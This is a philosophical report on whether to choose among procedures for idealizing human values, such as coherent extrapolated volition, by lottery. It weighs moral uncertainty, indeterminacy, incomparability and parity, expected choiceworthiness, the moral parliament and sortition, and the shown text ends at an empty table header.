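# When to randomize among procedures for idealizing human values: uncertainty, indeterminacy, incomparability and parity

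## Choosing among ways to idealize values, and why there may be no clear winner

An idealization procedure is a specified way of getting from the values people have to the values they would have under better conditions, such as full information or long reflection. Philosophers have used such procedures to define what is good for a person, and some writers on artificial intelligence want a very capable AI system to serve people's idealized values rather than the wishes they express. Many procedures fit this description and they may give different results, so someone has to choose among them and may find that none is clearly best. One option is to pick the procedure by a lottery with stated odds. Whether this is sensible seems to depend on why no procedure is clearly best, and philosophers of value distinguish several different reasons.

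### Coherent extrapolated volition and the fully informed self

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a well-known proposal for AI, begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls an idealization procedure a "dynamic", meaning a rule that computes a volition from a description of someone's mind.

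Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does this for humankind. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Knowing more addresses the example of the boxes. Thinking faster covers someone who would see a much simpler way to reach a banana after another week of thought. The clause about the people we wish we were covers Fred, who decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control.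 It reserves CEV for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated target.

The older philosophical version concerns one person's good. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's 1986 definition. In it, A+ is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of A's own constitution, circumstances and history. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. The last part of the definition matters because A+ and A are in different situations. A+ already knows everything and has no use for a good library, but A might benefit a great deal from one.

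### Why there are many procedures

Railton's definition leaves open whether to ask what the ideal self wants or what it would want for the ordinary self. CEV leaves several more such choices open.

One choice is how far to idealize Fred's values. Yudkowsky calls this "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result. At medium distance, he would need a long education before it looked obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Stopping early leaves more of Fred's mistakes in place, but going further may produce a result he cannot recognize as his own.

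Idealization procedures can also differ in which social influences they include. Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people predictably shape one another and sometimes make each other nicer. He also allows that some social influences may not be worth extrapolating, so the builder still has to choose which to include. The builder must also settle which desires have authority over others. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants Steve dead but also wishes to be free of hatred, and the wish overrides the hatred. A procedure that gave this higher-order wish no special rank might return a Fred who still wants Steve dead. Arbital leaves open which parts of the self should control the others. The order of learning could matter too, because someone who meets the arguments for retribution first may respond differently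 to the arguments against it.

Nobody has run a procedure for idealizing values on a person, so we have only arguments about whether different procedures would lead to different results. Yudkowsky thought that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle into different self-consistent end points, or might all converge on much the same one. He suggested surveying the possibilities to see whether one obviously stood out, and didn't mind if several remained, each best by its own criterion, so long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". He also thought that even a single procedure could give different results. He expected that copies of Fred who went through the same years of education in different branches of a quantum universe would probably write different AIs.

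There is some reason to expect different procedures to give different results. A person's values conflict from the start, and learning more facts does not by itself settle how much loyalty should count against honesty. The procedure needs a rule for such conflicts, and different rules will settle them differently. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection to accounts based on a fully informed adviser, and a review of her argument on BEARS, Brown University's online article review service, gives an example. A blunt person makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their failings. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to grasp that discomfort fully, and will therefore be moved by the friends' wishes. She may lack empathy herself and not be moved at all. A procedure that adds empathy and one that leaves her temperament alone could then give opposite advice, and it is not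 obvious which is mistaken.

According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes about it don't cohere, as might happen with pizza toppings, and if the wishes cohere on nothing, the builder has probably picked a silly way of extrapolating them. This covers disagreement between people under one procedure, but it doesn't help a builder who has two respectable procedures with coherent but different outputs.

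### Procedures S and D

The discussion from here on uses a simple example. Procedure S extrapolates each person by giving a simulated version of them the facts and a great deal of time to reflect, without contact with anyone else. Procedure D gives the same people the same facts and the same amount of time, but has them deliberate as a group. In both cases the AI then acts wherever the resulting people agree, so S and D differ only in whether people reflect alone or together.

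A valuation is one complete standard for scoring the procedures, and there are two. Valuation v1 measures fidelity to people's starting values, and v2 measures correction of error. S scores 10 on v1 and 0 on v2, and D scores the reverse. These scores assume that people who reflect alone stay close to their starting values but have nobody to point out their blind spots, while people in a group catch one another's mistakes but also bend to whoever argues best.

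The scores are stipulated and crude. Real private reflection would surely correct some errors. One could also dispute the v1 column. If growing up among others is part of who people are, as the remark about the padded cell suggests, the solitary procedure is the unfaithful one. Treating ten points of fidelity as equal to ten points of correction is also a substantive assumption, which some of the conditions below require and others rule out.

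### Five conditions that leave no clear winner

In a case of uncertainty, there is a right standard, but the chooser does not know which it is. If it is v1, then S is better than D by ten points, whatever anyone believes. She can give v1 a probability, say 0.7, that describes her evidence, and more inquiry could in principle settle the matter.

If two options are exactly equal, there is a fact about how they rank, which is that they tie. For instance, the right standard might give v1 and v2 half the weight each on a common scale, so that S and D both score 5. In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) gives a demanding definition of equality. Two options are equal when they are comparable, neither is better, and anything equal in value to one is also equal in value to the other. Her example is a dollar bill and four quarters.

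The comparison between S and D is indeterminate if no fact settles which is the better idealization, just as no fact settles whether a borderline shade is red. The phrase "better idealization" would then have more than one admissible sharpening, or permissible way of making it precise. S is better on one sharpening, v1, and D is better on another, v2. On each sharpening, one procedure is better, but there is no fact about which one is better overall, so further research would not help. According to Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, John Broome and others explain hard comparisons in general this way. On their view, one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) does hold, but it is indeterminate which.

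Two options are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. If S and D were incomparable, fidelity and correction would both be real merits, but nothing would combine them into an overall verdict. The claim "either S is better or D is better" would then be false, whereas under indeterminacy it is true. Andersson and Herlitz add that such claims only make sense relative to a "covering consideration", the respect in which one is comparing. For S and D, this is goodness as an idealization of these people's values. This requirement distinguishes incomparability from nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number four tastes better than the colour blue. S and D can each be judged as idealizations, even if they are incomparable.

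The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that two things can be on a par, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) asks whether the difference in value between two options has a direction, favouring one of them, and whether it has a size. The difference has both when one option is better, neither when they are equally good, and a size but no direction when they are on a par. Her example is the taste of lemon sorbet, which is tart and refreshing, and of apple pie, which is sweet and comforting. She argues that two options will be on a par if they are qualitatively very different in the relevant value but in the same neighbourhood overall. S and D would fit if both were respectable idealizations, good in such different ways that nobody could call the gap between them zero, and the gap favoured neither. Parity differs from incomparability in that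 the two options can still be compared.

Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions actually occur. Broome thinks that what others call incomparability or parity is really vagueness, while Chang thinks indeterminacy is an unpromising explanation of why choices are hard. Andersson and Herlitz call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the cause. This report uses the word in the same way. Chang uses it more narrowly, for things that no common unit measures, so one of them can still be plainly better.

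We can't tell from the scores which condition holds. Schoenfield describes a model of parity that uses a set of valuations instead of a single one. A is better than B if every valuation scores it higher, worse if every valuation scores it lower, and equal if every valuation scores the two the same. If the valuations disagree, A and B are on a par. So if the set contains v1 and v2, S and D are on a par. But Schoenfield assumes from the start that parity exists. The same four numbers also fit the other three conditions, because the dispute is over what the valuations are. A believer in indeterminacy can call v1 and v2 sharpenings, a believer in incomparability can call them two merits that can't be combined, and an uncertain chooser can call them two hypotheses about the truth.

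### The small-improvement test

One of the conditions, exact equality, has a reasonably good test. If two options are equal in value, improving either one slightly should make it the better of the two. For example, adding a penny to the four quarters makes them worth more than the dollar bill. But a little sugar may improve a cup of tea and still leave it neither better nor worse than the coffee, in which case the tea and the coffee were not equally good to begin with.

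To run the test on S and D, let S+ be S with a small improvement, perhaps a more accurate record of each person's memories at the start. S+ scores one point higher than S on both valuations.

| Procedure | Score on v1 (fidelity) | Score on v2 (correction) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 |
| S+ | 11 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The argument then runs as Chang sets it out, with one covering consideration held fixed throughout:

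1. S is neither better nor worse than D.
2. S+ is better than S. (It scores higher on both valuations.)
3. S+ is not better than D. (It wins on v1 by 11 to 0 and loses on v2 by 10 to 1.)
4. If S and D were equally good, anything better than S would be better than D, and so S+ would be better than D. By step 3 it is not. So S and D are not equally good.

If the right standard were the half-and-half average, step 3 would fail. S+ would score 6 and D would score 5, so the improvement would break the tie.

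The test rules out equality but little else. Parity and incomparability are both consistent with every step. Indeterminacy fits a little awkwardly, because S is better on one sharpening and D is better on the other, so "neither is better" is false on each. The indeterminist can instead say that neither is *determinately* better. The conclusion that S and D are not equal still holds, because they do not tie on either sharpening.

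Ignorance is the greater worry, because it can feel exactly the same to the chooser. If v1 is the right standard, S+ is better than D, but a chooser who does not know this will hesitate between S+ and D just as she hesitated between S and D. Her hesitation means only that she can't tell whether S+ is better, while step 3 requires the judgement that S+ is not better.

Chang has two general replies. The first is that some judgements carry first-personal authority: a diner who has tasted both desserts, and then the pie again with whipped cream, is not missing any information about which tastes better to her. Chang also denies that the judgement must amount to knowledge. A person can be practically certain that neither option is better, much as she can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, though she needs more confidence as the stakes rise. Neither reply transfers easily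 to S and D. We idealize people's values because their present judgement about those values may be wrong, so it is doubtful that anyone has a diner's authority over which procedure idealizes her better. The stakes are also about as high as they get when an AI acts on everyone's behalf, so practical certainty would require a great deal of confidence.

### Lotteries, picking and repeated choices

A chooser who cannot rank S and D must still take one of them. Picking is taking one option without a reason that favours it over the others. (Chang uses "picking" more narrowly, for arbitrary selection between equals.) She can pick without any device, by running whichever procedure the engineers finished first. Or she can hold a lottery, in which she fixes the odds beforehand, not necessarily evenly, and lets a device decide. Either way she gets S or D, with the same scores, so any advantage of a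 lottery must lie in something other than the quality of the result. The obvious possible advantages are that others can check the odds and that an unnoticed preference can't decide the outcome.

It also matters what the lottery chooses among. The CEV literature mentions chance a few times, mostly for other purposes. Yudkowsky joked that he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the AI program's random seeds and then auction off the dice. Arbital has an example about fetching one kind of juice for two people who share no favourite, and suggests flipping "a coin or something" to decide who wins, which is a lottery between people. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 shows how badly such a lottery can go, crediting Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in a scheme where people with different values negotiate and a random participant becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of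 people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Then a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, slightly worse than nothing, and the 1% can demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. A lottery over S and D is less exposed to this problem because the chooser decides which procedures to include, but the problem is still a reason to include only procedures whose selection she could accept.

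It also matters whether the choice is repeated. If the AI tosses a fair coin every year to choose its procedure, then over a long run it will use S and D about half the time each and average about 5 on each valuation. If it tosses the coin only once, its expected score on each valuation is still 5, but it will permanently get 10 on one and 0 on the other.

A series of choices that each look permissible in isolation can end in a worse option than the first, a risk Andersson and Herlitz illustrate with pieces of fruit. In the example, the AI might begin with S+, switch to D, which is no worse than S+, and later switch to S, which is no worse than D. But S is worse than S+ on both valuations. If the AI then paid a fee to move back to S+, it would be where it started, minus the fee.

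Whether the choice of a procedure is a one-off depends partly on design. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be only an initial dynamic, able to replace itself with whatever people's extrapolated wishes favoured. He also thought that some starting points prevent later revision. An AI that gave each individual's volition its own separate effect could not rewrite the rules between individuals, so one could move from a collective procedure to that arrangement but not back. We treat the choice between S and D as a one-off here, except when discussing repeated choices.

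It is an open question whether the chooser should toss a coin only when her problem is something other than ignorance, and if so, whether indeterminacy, incomparability and parity all make a coin toss appropriate. If there is a right answer and her evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for v1, a fair coin will select D half the time, against the evidence. That objection does not apply if there is no right answer. But there are also arguments for randomizing under uncertainty, and Chang, who thinks a coin toss is perfectly acceptable between equals, considers it irrational between options on a par, because one can commit oneself to an option instead.

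## The case for choosing the best-supported procedure under uncertainty

A chooser faces moral uncertainty if she doesn't know which of the two valuations is correct, even if she knows exactly how S and D would run. Suppose her evidence makes v1 60% likely and v2 40% likely. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability. S has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and D has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so on this advice she should run S.

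### Why a lottery cannot beat its best member

Any lottery between S, which is worth 6, and D, which is worth 4, has an expected value between 4 and 6. A fair coin gives 5, and a lottery that matches her evidence, with a 60% chance of S and a 40% chance of D, gives 5.2.

| Choice | Average score if v1 is correct | Average score if v2 is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 | 6 |
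| D | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Even lottery | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60/40 lottery | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

The result holds for any number of procedures and valuations. Let E₁, E₂, … Eₙ be the expected values of the procedures, and let p₁, p₂, … pₙ be their chances in the lottery, which add up to 1. The lottery's expected value is then

p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₙEₙ.

If M is the largest of the expected values, then no term pᵢEᵢ is greater than pᵢM, and the sum is at most (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) × M = M. The lottery's expected value equals M only if every procedure with some chance of selection is worth M. Otherwise, each inferior procedure lowers the lottery's expected value by its chance of selection multiplied by its shortfall from M. In the 60/40 lottery, D has a 40% chance and falls 2 points short of S, so the lottery's expected value is 0.8 points below that of S.

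The derivation assumes that the device is independent of the moral question. If it came up S more often when v1 was correct, it would be evidence about the valuations, and the chooser should consult it before deciding. The derivation also assumes that a lottery has no value beyond that of the procedures it might select, and that a single set of probabilities describes her evidence. The result follows by arithmetic within this framework, but defenders of proportional chances voting (which gives each theory a chance of deciding equal to its probability) and of ambiguity aversion (a dislike of acting on unsettled probabilities) reject parts of it.

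The 60/40 lottery is less likely to select the right procedure than choosing S outright, though it may seem to respect the evidence. She gets the right procedure if v1 is correct and the device selects S, or if v2 is correct and the device selects D. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, against 0.6 if she runs S. In general, if her credence (degree of belief) in the likelier valuation is c, matching the odds to it lowers her chance of being right by (1 − c)(2c − 1). At 90% credence, her chance of being right would fall from 90% to 82%.

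Risk aversion does not favor the lottery here either, because her chance of scoring 0 is 40% with S and 48% with the 60/40 lottery.

### The best-supported procedure need not be the likeliest

Comparing how often she is right, 52% against 60%, is enough only if both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose D scores 20 on v2 instead of 10. D's expected value is now 0.4 × 20 = 8 and S's is still 6, so she should run D even though S is probably the better procedure. She will be right only 40% of the time, less often than with the matching lottery, but she gains twice as much when she is. S would have the higher expected value only if her credence in v1 were above two thirds.

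*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives an example with the same credences. Someone with a windfall to give away is 60% confident in special obligations to family and 40% confident in an impartial view that favours the most effective charity. On the first view, giving to the family scores 60 and giving to the charity scores 40. On the second, giving to the family scores 10 and giving to the charity scores 1,000. Giving to the charity therefore has an expected score of 424, compared with 40 for giving to the family, even though the view that favours the family is more likely.

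The best-supported option can even be one that is certainly not the best. In Frank Jackson's example, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives numbers, a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that either B or C would do better.

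This suggests a compromise procedure as an alternative for anyone drawn to a lottery because it seems to give each valuation its due. For example, a hybrid in which people first reflect alone and then deliberate together might score 8 on both v1 and v2. With D's original score of 10, the hybrid would be worth 8, while S and all lotteries between S and D would be worth at most 6. The 5s in the even lottery's row of the table are averages that no single toss produces, so the lottery only looks like a compromise of this kind. But a hybrid that scored only 5 on each valuation would be worth less than S, at least for someone who doesn't mind risk.

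### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the fullest defence of choosing this way. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its "choiceworthiness". Under their rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the chooser scores each option's choiceworthiness on each moral theory, weights each score by her credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest total. Under the simplest rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she acts on the theory she finds most credible. With the original scores, she chooses S under both rules. If D scores 20 on v2, she still chooses S under My Favourite Theory, but chooses D if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness.

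MacAskill and colleagues object that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. Under it, someone with 51% credence in one theory would have to run a 49% risk of grave wrongdoing to avoid a slight wrong. They also object that what it recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the chooser notices that v1 comes in two versions, which differ over a detail about childhood values, and splits her 60% evenly between them. Her favourite is now v2, at 40% against 30% and 30%, so she must switch from S to D, even though both versions of v1 favour S and she has learned nothing that counts against it.

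Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if the chooser is certain she will never face a situation where they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the chooser may then have little credence even in her favourite theory. She could have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism even where it conflicts with all 98 variants.

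Gustafsson was not persuaded by that reply, but he has since given up the theory for a different reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) centres on a chooser who is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new argument is about to raise her credence in one of them, say to 60%. She will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she will take the first option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is correct, the argument will favour it with probability 0.6, so her plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standard, while always taking the other option would score 4. The same calculation holds if the second theory is correct, so her plan is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. This result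 doesn't depend on comparing one theory's points with the other's. A builder who expects to learn more about S and D before choosing is in a similar position.

My Favourite Theory requires less than the expectational rule. It needs a way of counting theories, a single favourite, and that theory's account of which options are permissible. The expectational rule needs a probability for each theory, and each theory must supply an interval scale, on which it makes sense to say that one difference is twice as large as another. It also needs a common scale, so that a unit of value on one theory can be compared with a unit on another.

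### The problem of a common scale

The change from 10 to 20 shows why the common scale matters. An interval scale has no natural unit, which is why temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If v2 supplies only an interval scale, doubling all its scores changes nothing in v2, because the order of the procedures and the ratios between the gaps stay the same. But the doubling raises D from 4 to 8 and reverses the recommendation. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. He distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which arises when two theories involve different conceptions of choiceworthiness, making it doubtful that their scores measure the same thing.

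The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three strategies for getting a common scale, one of which is to look for common ground. In an example from the online essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. His two theories value human pleasure equally and differ only over whether the pleasure and pain of fish count, so his own enjoyment of the meal fixes the exchange rate between them. There might be similar common ground for comparing S and D. S+ gained a point on each valuation because its memory records are more accurate. If v1 and v2 value accurate records equally, one point on v1 is worth one point on v2. But this equality is a substantive claim, and someone who cares mainly about fidelity might well care more about the records.

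Another strategy assumes a universal scale of choiceworthiness on which every moral theory places its options. Gustafsson objects that two versions of utilitarianism could then differ only in that one assigns larger amounts of value throughout, and no argument for utilitarianism favours either version. The two versions of v2 differ in the same way, and the case for correcting people's errors gives no reason to assign D 10 rather than 20. If the chooser split her 40% evenly between the versions, D would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 6, the same as S, but she has no evident reason to split it evenly.

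The last strategy adjusts the scales so that equally probable theories have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. With only S and D available, this makes D's 20 irrelevant, and the more probable valuation always determines the choice. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead equalize how widely each theory's scores spread over all possible options. This requires a way to weight infinitely many options, and it isn't obvious that a non-arbitrary one exists.

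I find none of these fully convincing as a general solution, though common ground looks workable where two valuations overlap a lot. Gustafsson thinks the exchange rates are probably arbitrary. He thinks maximizing expected value may still be the best approach available, because a chooser who keeps to one set of rates avoids the failure he found in My Favourite Theory.

Without a common scale, the averaging argument against the lottery fails, because nobody can add v1 points to v2 points. The comparison of 52% with 60% still holds, since it uses only probabilities, but it favours S only if the chance of being right is what matters, and the stakes cases make that doubtful. But given any fixed exchange rate, either S or D does at least as well as every lottery between them. If there is a correct rate and the chooser doesn't know it, she can assign probabilities to the possible rates and use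 the averaging argument again. If there is no correct rate, she has a problem besides ignorance.

### Whether moral uncertainty calls for different treatment

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that a person's moral uncertainty affects what she ought to do, which they think depends on the true moral principles and on her evidence about non-moral facts. Weatherson argues that someone who hedges between moral theories is concerned with rightness as such, when she should be concerned with the things that actually matter, such as other people's welfare. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can't easily find out the true principles and have to decide somehow. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* defends hedging on the ground that practical rationality depends on what the agent believes about the value of her options. Weatherson's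 view doesn't support a lottery, because it implies that if v1 is correct, a person ought to run S, whatever credence she has in v2.

Another objection is that moral truths are necessary truths. There is a real chance of rain tomorrow, but if v1 is correct, it could not have been otherwise, so giving it a 60% chance seems out of place. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the thousandth decimal digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet someone who has not worked it out should have 10% credence that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense, and does not know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it might be worth a great deal to her to find out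 which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

The same could easily happen with S and D. A chooser might doubt that group deliberation corrects errors because she is unsure how people behave in groups, or because she is unsure what counts as an error about values, and she may not be able to separate the two. This seems to me a good reason to use one rule for both kinds of uncertainty. The π example is less helpful about where the credences come from. The ten digits turn up about equally often, which is why 10% is the right credence, but nothing comparable supports 60% for v1. MacAskill and colleagues say that imprecise credences should change the rule for moral uncertainty in the same way as the rule for factual uncertainty. At the original scores, a vague credence doesn't change the choice as long as its whole range lies above one half.

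Expected choiceworthiness may also be undefined. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, a list of requirements and prohibitions with no scores to average. An option with infinite value on one theory and infinite disvalue on another also has no expected value. Very large finite scores cause a different problem, which Makins calls "swamping". If the chooser moved just 1% of her credence from v2 to an outlandish valuation on which D scores 1,000 and S scores 0, D's expected choiceworthiness would be 13.9, well above that of S. Makins proposes to replace each theory's own score with the strength of the chooser's desire for the option, on the supposition that the theory is true. This may suit a private decision about giving. It is less attractive when one person's desires would determine how an AI that acts for everybody compares value across theories.

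*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) makes the most sweeping claim. From impossibility results, Côté concludes that, on minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. MacAskill and colleagues apply their rule only where the chooser can determine the expectation, and use other methods elsewhere, including a voting rule for theories that only rank options. That is a reasonable way to handle the Ten Commandments. It would not answer Côté if his definitions are right, because there might then be no cases left for the rule to cover. But his conclusion applies to every rule for moral uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer a randomizing rule.

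### Exact ties

If the chooser's credence in v1 is exactly one half, S and D each have an expected value of 5 at the original scores. Every lottery between them also has an expected value of 5, so tossing a coin is neither better nor worse in expectation than choosing either procedure directly. The tie therefore gives her no more reason to toss a coin than to choose in some other arbitrary way, such as running whichever procedure the engineers finished first.

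Ties are more awkward for My Favourite Theory because they leave no single favourite to follow. MacAskill and colleagues write that "[p]icking one theory at random seems arbitrary", but letting the chooser follow either one on each occasion has odd results. They imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. Under this rule, he could appropriately try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

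A tie in expected value also differs from equality between the procedures, because one of them is still ten points better. If the chooser could find out which, she would be sure of 10 points instead of expecting 5, so conclusive evidence would be worth up to 5 points to her. Even weak evidence would break the tie. At 51% credence in v1, S has an expected value of 5.1 and D has 4.9. She therefore has a reason to keep investigating as long as it takes little time or effort, and she can delay flipping the coin until then.

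## The case for randomizing even under uncertainty

Several arguments for randomizing under uncertainty depend on denying one of the assumptions behind the averaging argument. Others start from the premise that if someone has 40% credence in a theory, that theory should have roughly 40% of the influence over what she does, whether or not this maximizes anything.

### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. A morally uncertain person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and does what the parliament would decide. If she has 60% credence in v1 and 40% in v2, a parliament of 100 has 60 delegates for v1 and 40 for v2. Nobody has to compare v1 points with v2 points, because a theory's power depends only on her credence in it.

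Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting for the parliament. The delegates first negotiate over a motion, in this case which procedure to run. They can trade votes on this motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates make no deal, S has a 60% chance of winning and D has 40%, as in the lottery that matched the chooser's credences.

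The prospect of a lottery changes how the delegates bargain. If the option with the most votes won, v1's 60 delegates would get S and would have no reason to offer the others anything. Under a proportional lottery, they face a 40% chance of D, so they expect 6 points by their own standard, and v2's delegates expect 4 by theirs. Suppose someone proposes a hybrid procedure that scores 6.5 on v1 and 4.5 on v2. Both groups prefer the hybrid to the lottery, so all 100 delegates can vote for it, which makes it certain to win. A chooser who maximized expected value would pick S instead, because S is worth 6 and the hybrid is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 5.7. Newberry and Ord count this kind of difference in the parliament's favour, since they think that maximizing expected choiceworthiness too often leads to extreme options. A defender of expected value would say that the chooser has given up 0.3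 points for a compromise.

Newberry and Ord's own example has more than two theories. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Under My Favourite Theory she picks the pie. If she instead picks the option most likely to be permissible, she has the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. In the parliament, 60 delegates badly want to keep votes away from the pie and 10 want to keep them away from the clams, while nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, though they admit that the example lacks the detail to prove it.

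They stipulate that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Actually running the lottery could select an option that almost every delegate rejected, which would be hard to defend however fair the odds were. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

If S and D are the only options and no compromise is available, S therefore wins by 60 votes to 40 every time, and the chooser acts just as she would if she maximized expected value. This is a little awkward for the proposal, because Newberry and Ord introduced the lottery partly to protect minorities from a permanent majority, and it gives v2's delegates no protection here.

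They also concede that the majority preferences in a parliament can form a cycle. Suppose there is a third procedure, H, and three equally credible theories, which rank the procedures S, D, H; D, H, S; and H, S, D. Two thirds of the delegates prefer S to D, two thirds D to H, and two thirds H to S. A builder who compared the procedures in pairs would never settle on one. Deciding everything in one enormous vote would avoid inconsistent sequences of choices, but nobody could work out the result.

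### The sortition model

The sortition model, which comes from online discussions of moral uncertainty, does run the lottery. Someone with 60% credence in theory v1 uses a random number to pick which theory to follow, giving v1 a 60% chance, and then acts on that theory alone. She can draw again for each decision or at fixed intervals, such as once a day.

The model is attractive partly because it needs no common scale. It also avoids My Favourite Theory's problem with how theories are counted, because splitting v1 into two versions with 30% credence each still leaves S with a 60% chance. A theory with 51% credence doesn't determine every decision, and one with tiny credence can't dominate by assigning enormous stakes to a choice.

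But the model ignores stakes even when they are obvious. Suppose that one option is better than another by a ten-thousandth of a point on v1 and worse by a thousand points on v2. If the draw selects v1, she takes that option. In a parliament, v2's delegates could have persuaded v1's delegates to give it up in return for a very small concession, but the sortition model allows no bargaining.

Another objection is that drawing repeatedly can lose money. One of two envelopes contains $10 and the other contains fake money. You can buy either envelope for $1, and you then get 100 chances to pay another $1 to swap. You are 55% confident that the money is in the left-hand envelope. If you never swap, buying the left-hand envelope is worth $5.50 − $1 = $4.50 in expectation, and buying the right-hand one is worth $3.50. If you instead make a fresh draw at each chance, with odds of 55 to 45, the new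 draw will differ from the last one with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. On average, you will therefore pay about $50 for swaps, although the most you can win is $10.

A defender of sortition can reply that moral choices aren't like a fixed sum in an envelope. Each decision has its own stakes, and following v1 in one and v2 in the next may do some good by each standard. This reply is fair when the decisions are independent, but it doesn't help when every switch loses value on both valuations. Suppose an AI redraws its procedure each year at 60 to 40, and each switch loses a point on v1 and a point on v2. The AI switches with probability 0.48 a year, so over 24 redraws it can expect to lose about 11.5 points on each valuation. Since a procedure can gain at most 10 points, this is worse on both valuations than adopting the wrong procedure at the start and keeping it.

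If a single draw settles the matter permanently, the objection does not apply, but neither does the model's best defence, that each theory gets its turn in the long run.

### Ambiguity and worst cases

A chooser faces ambiguity when her evidence doesn't support any one probability. Nobody has good statistics on theories of idealization, so she might say only that her credence in v1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, rather than that v1 is 60% likely. That range includes values on both sides of one half, so S has the higher expected value at one end and D at the other.

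One cautious rule ranks options by their lowest expected value across the range. If p is her credence in v1, S is worth 10p and D is worth 10(1 − p), and each could be as low as 3. An even lottery between them is worth 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5, whatever p is, so the rule ranks it above both procedures. Any other odds give a lower worst expected value. With a 60% chance of S, for example, it falls to 4.6.

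Minimax regret gives a parallel result and needs no probabilities for the valuations. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option on the correct valuation, and the rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. The regret of S is 0 if v1 is correct and 10 points if v2 is correct, and the reverse holds for D. The even lottery has an expected regret of 5 in both cases.

| Choice | Expected value at credence 0.3 in v1 | Expected value at credence 0.7 in v1 | Worst expected value | Largest expected regret |
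|---|---|---|---|---|
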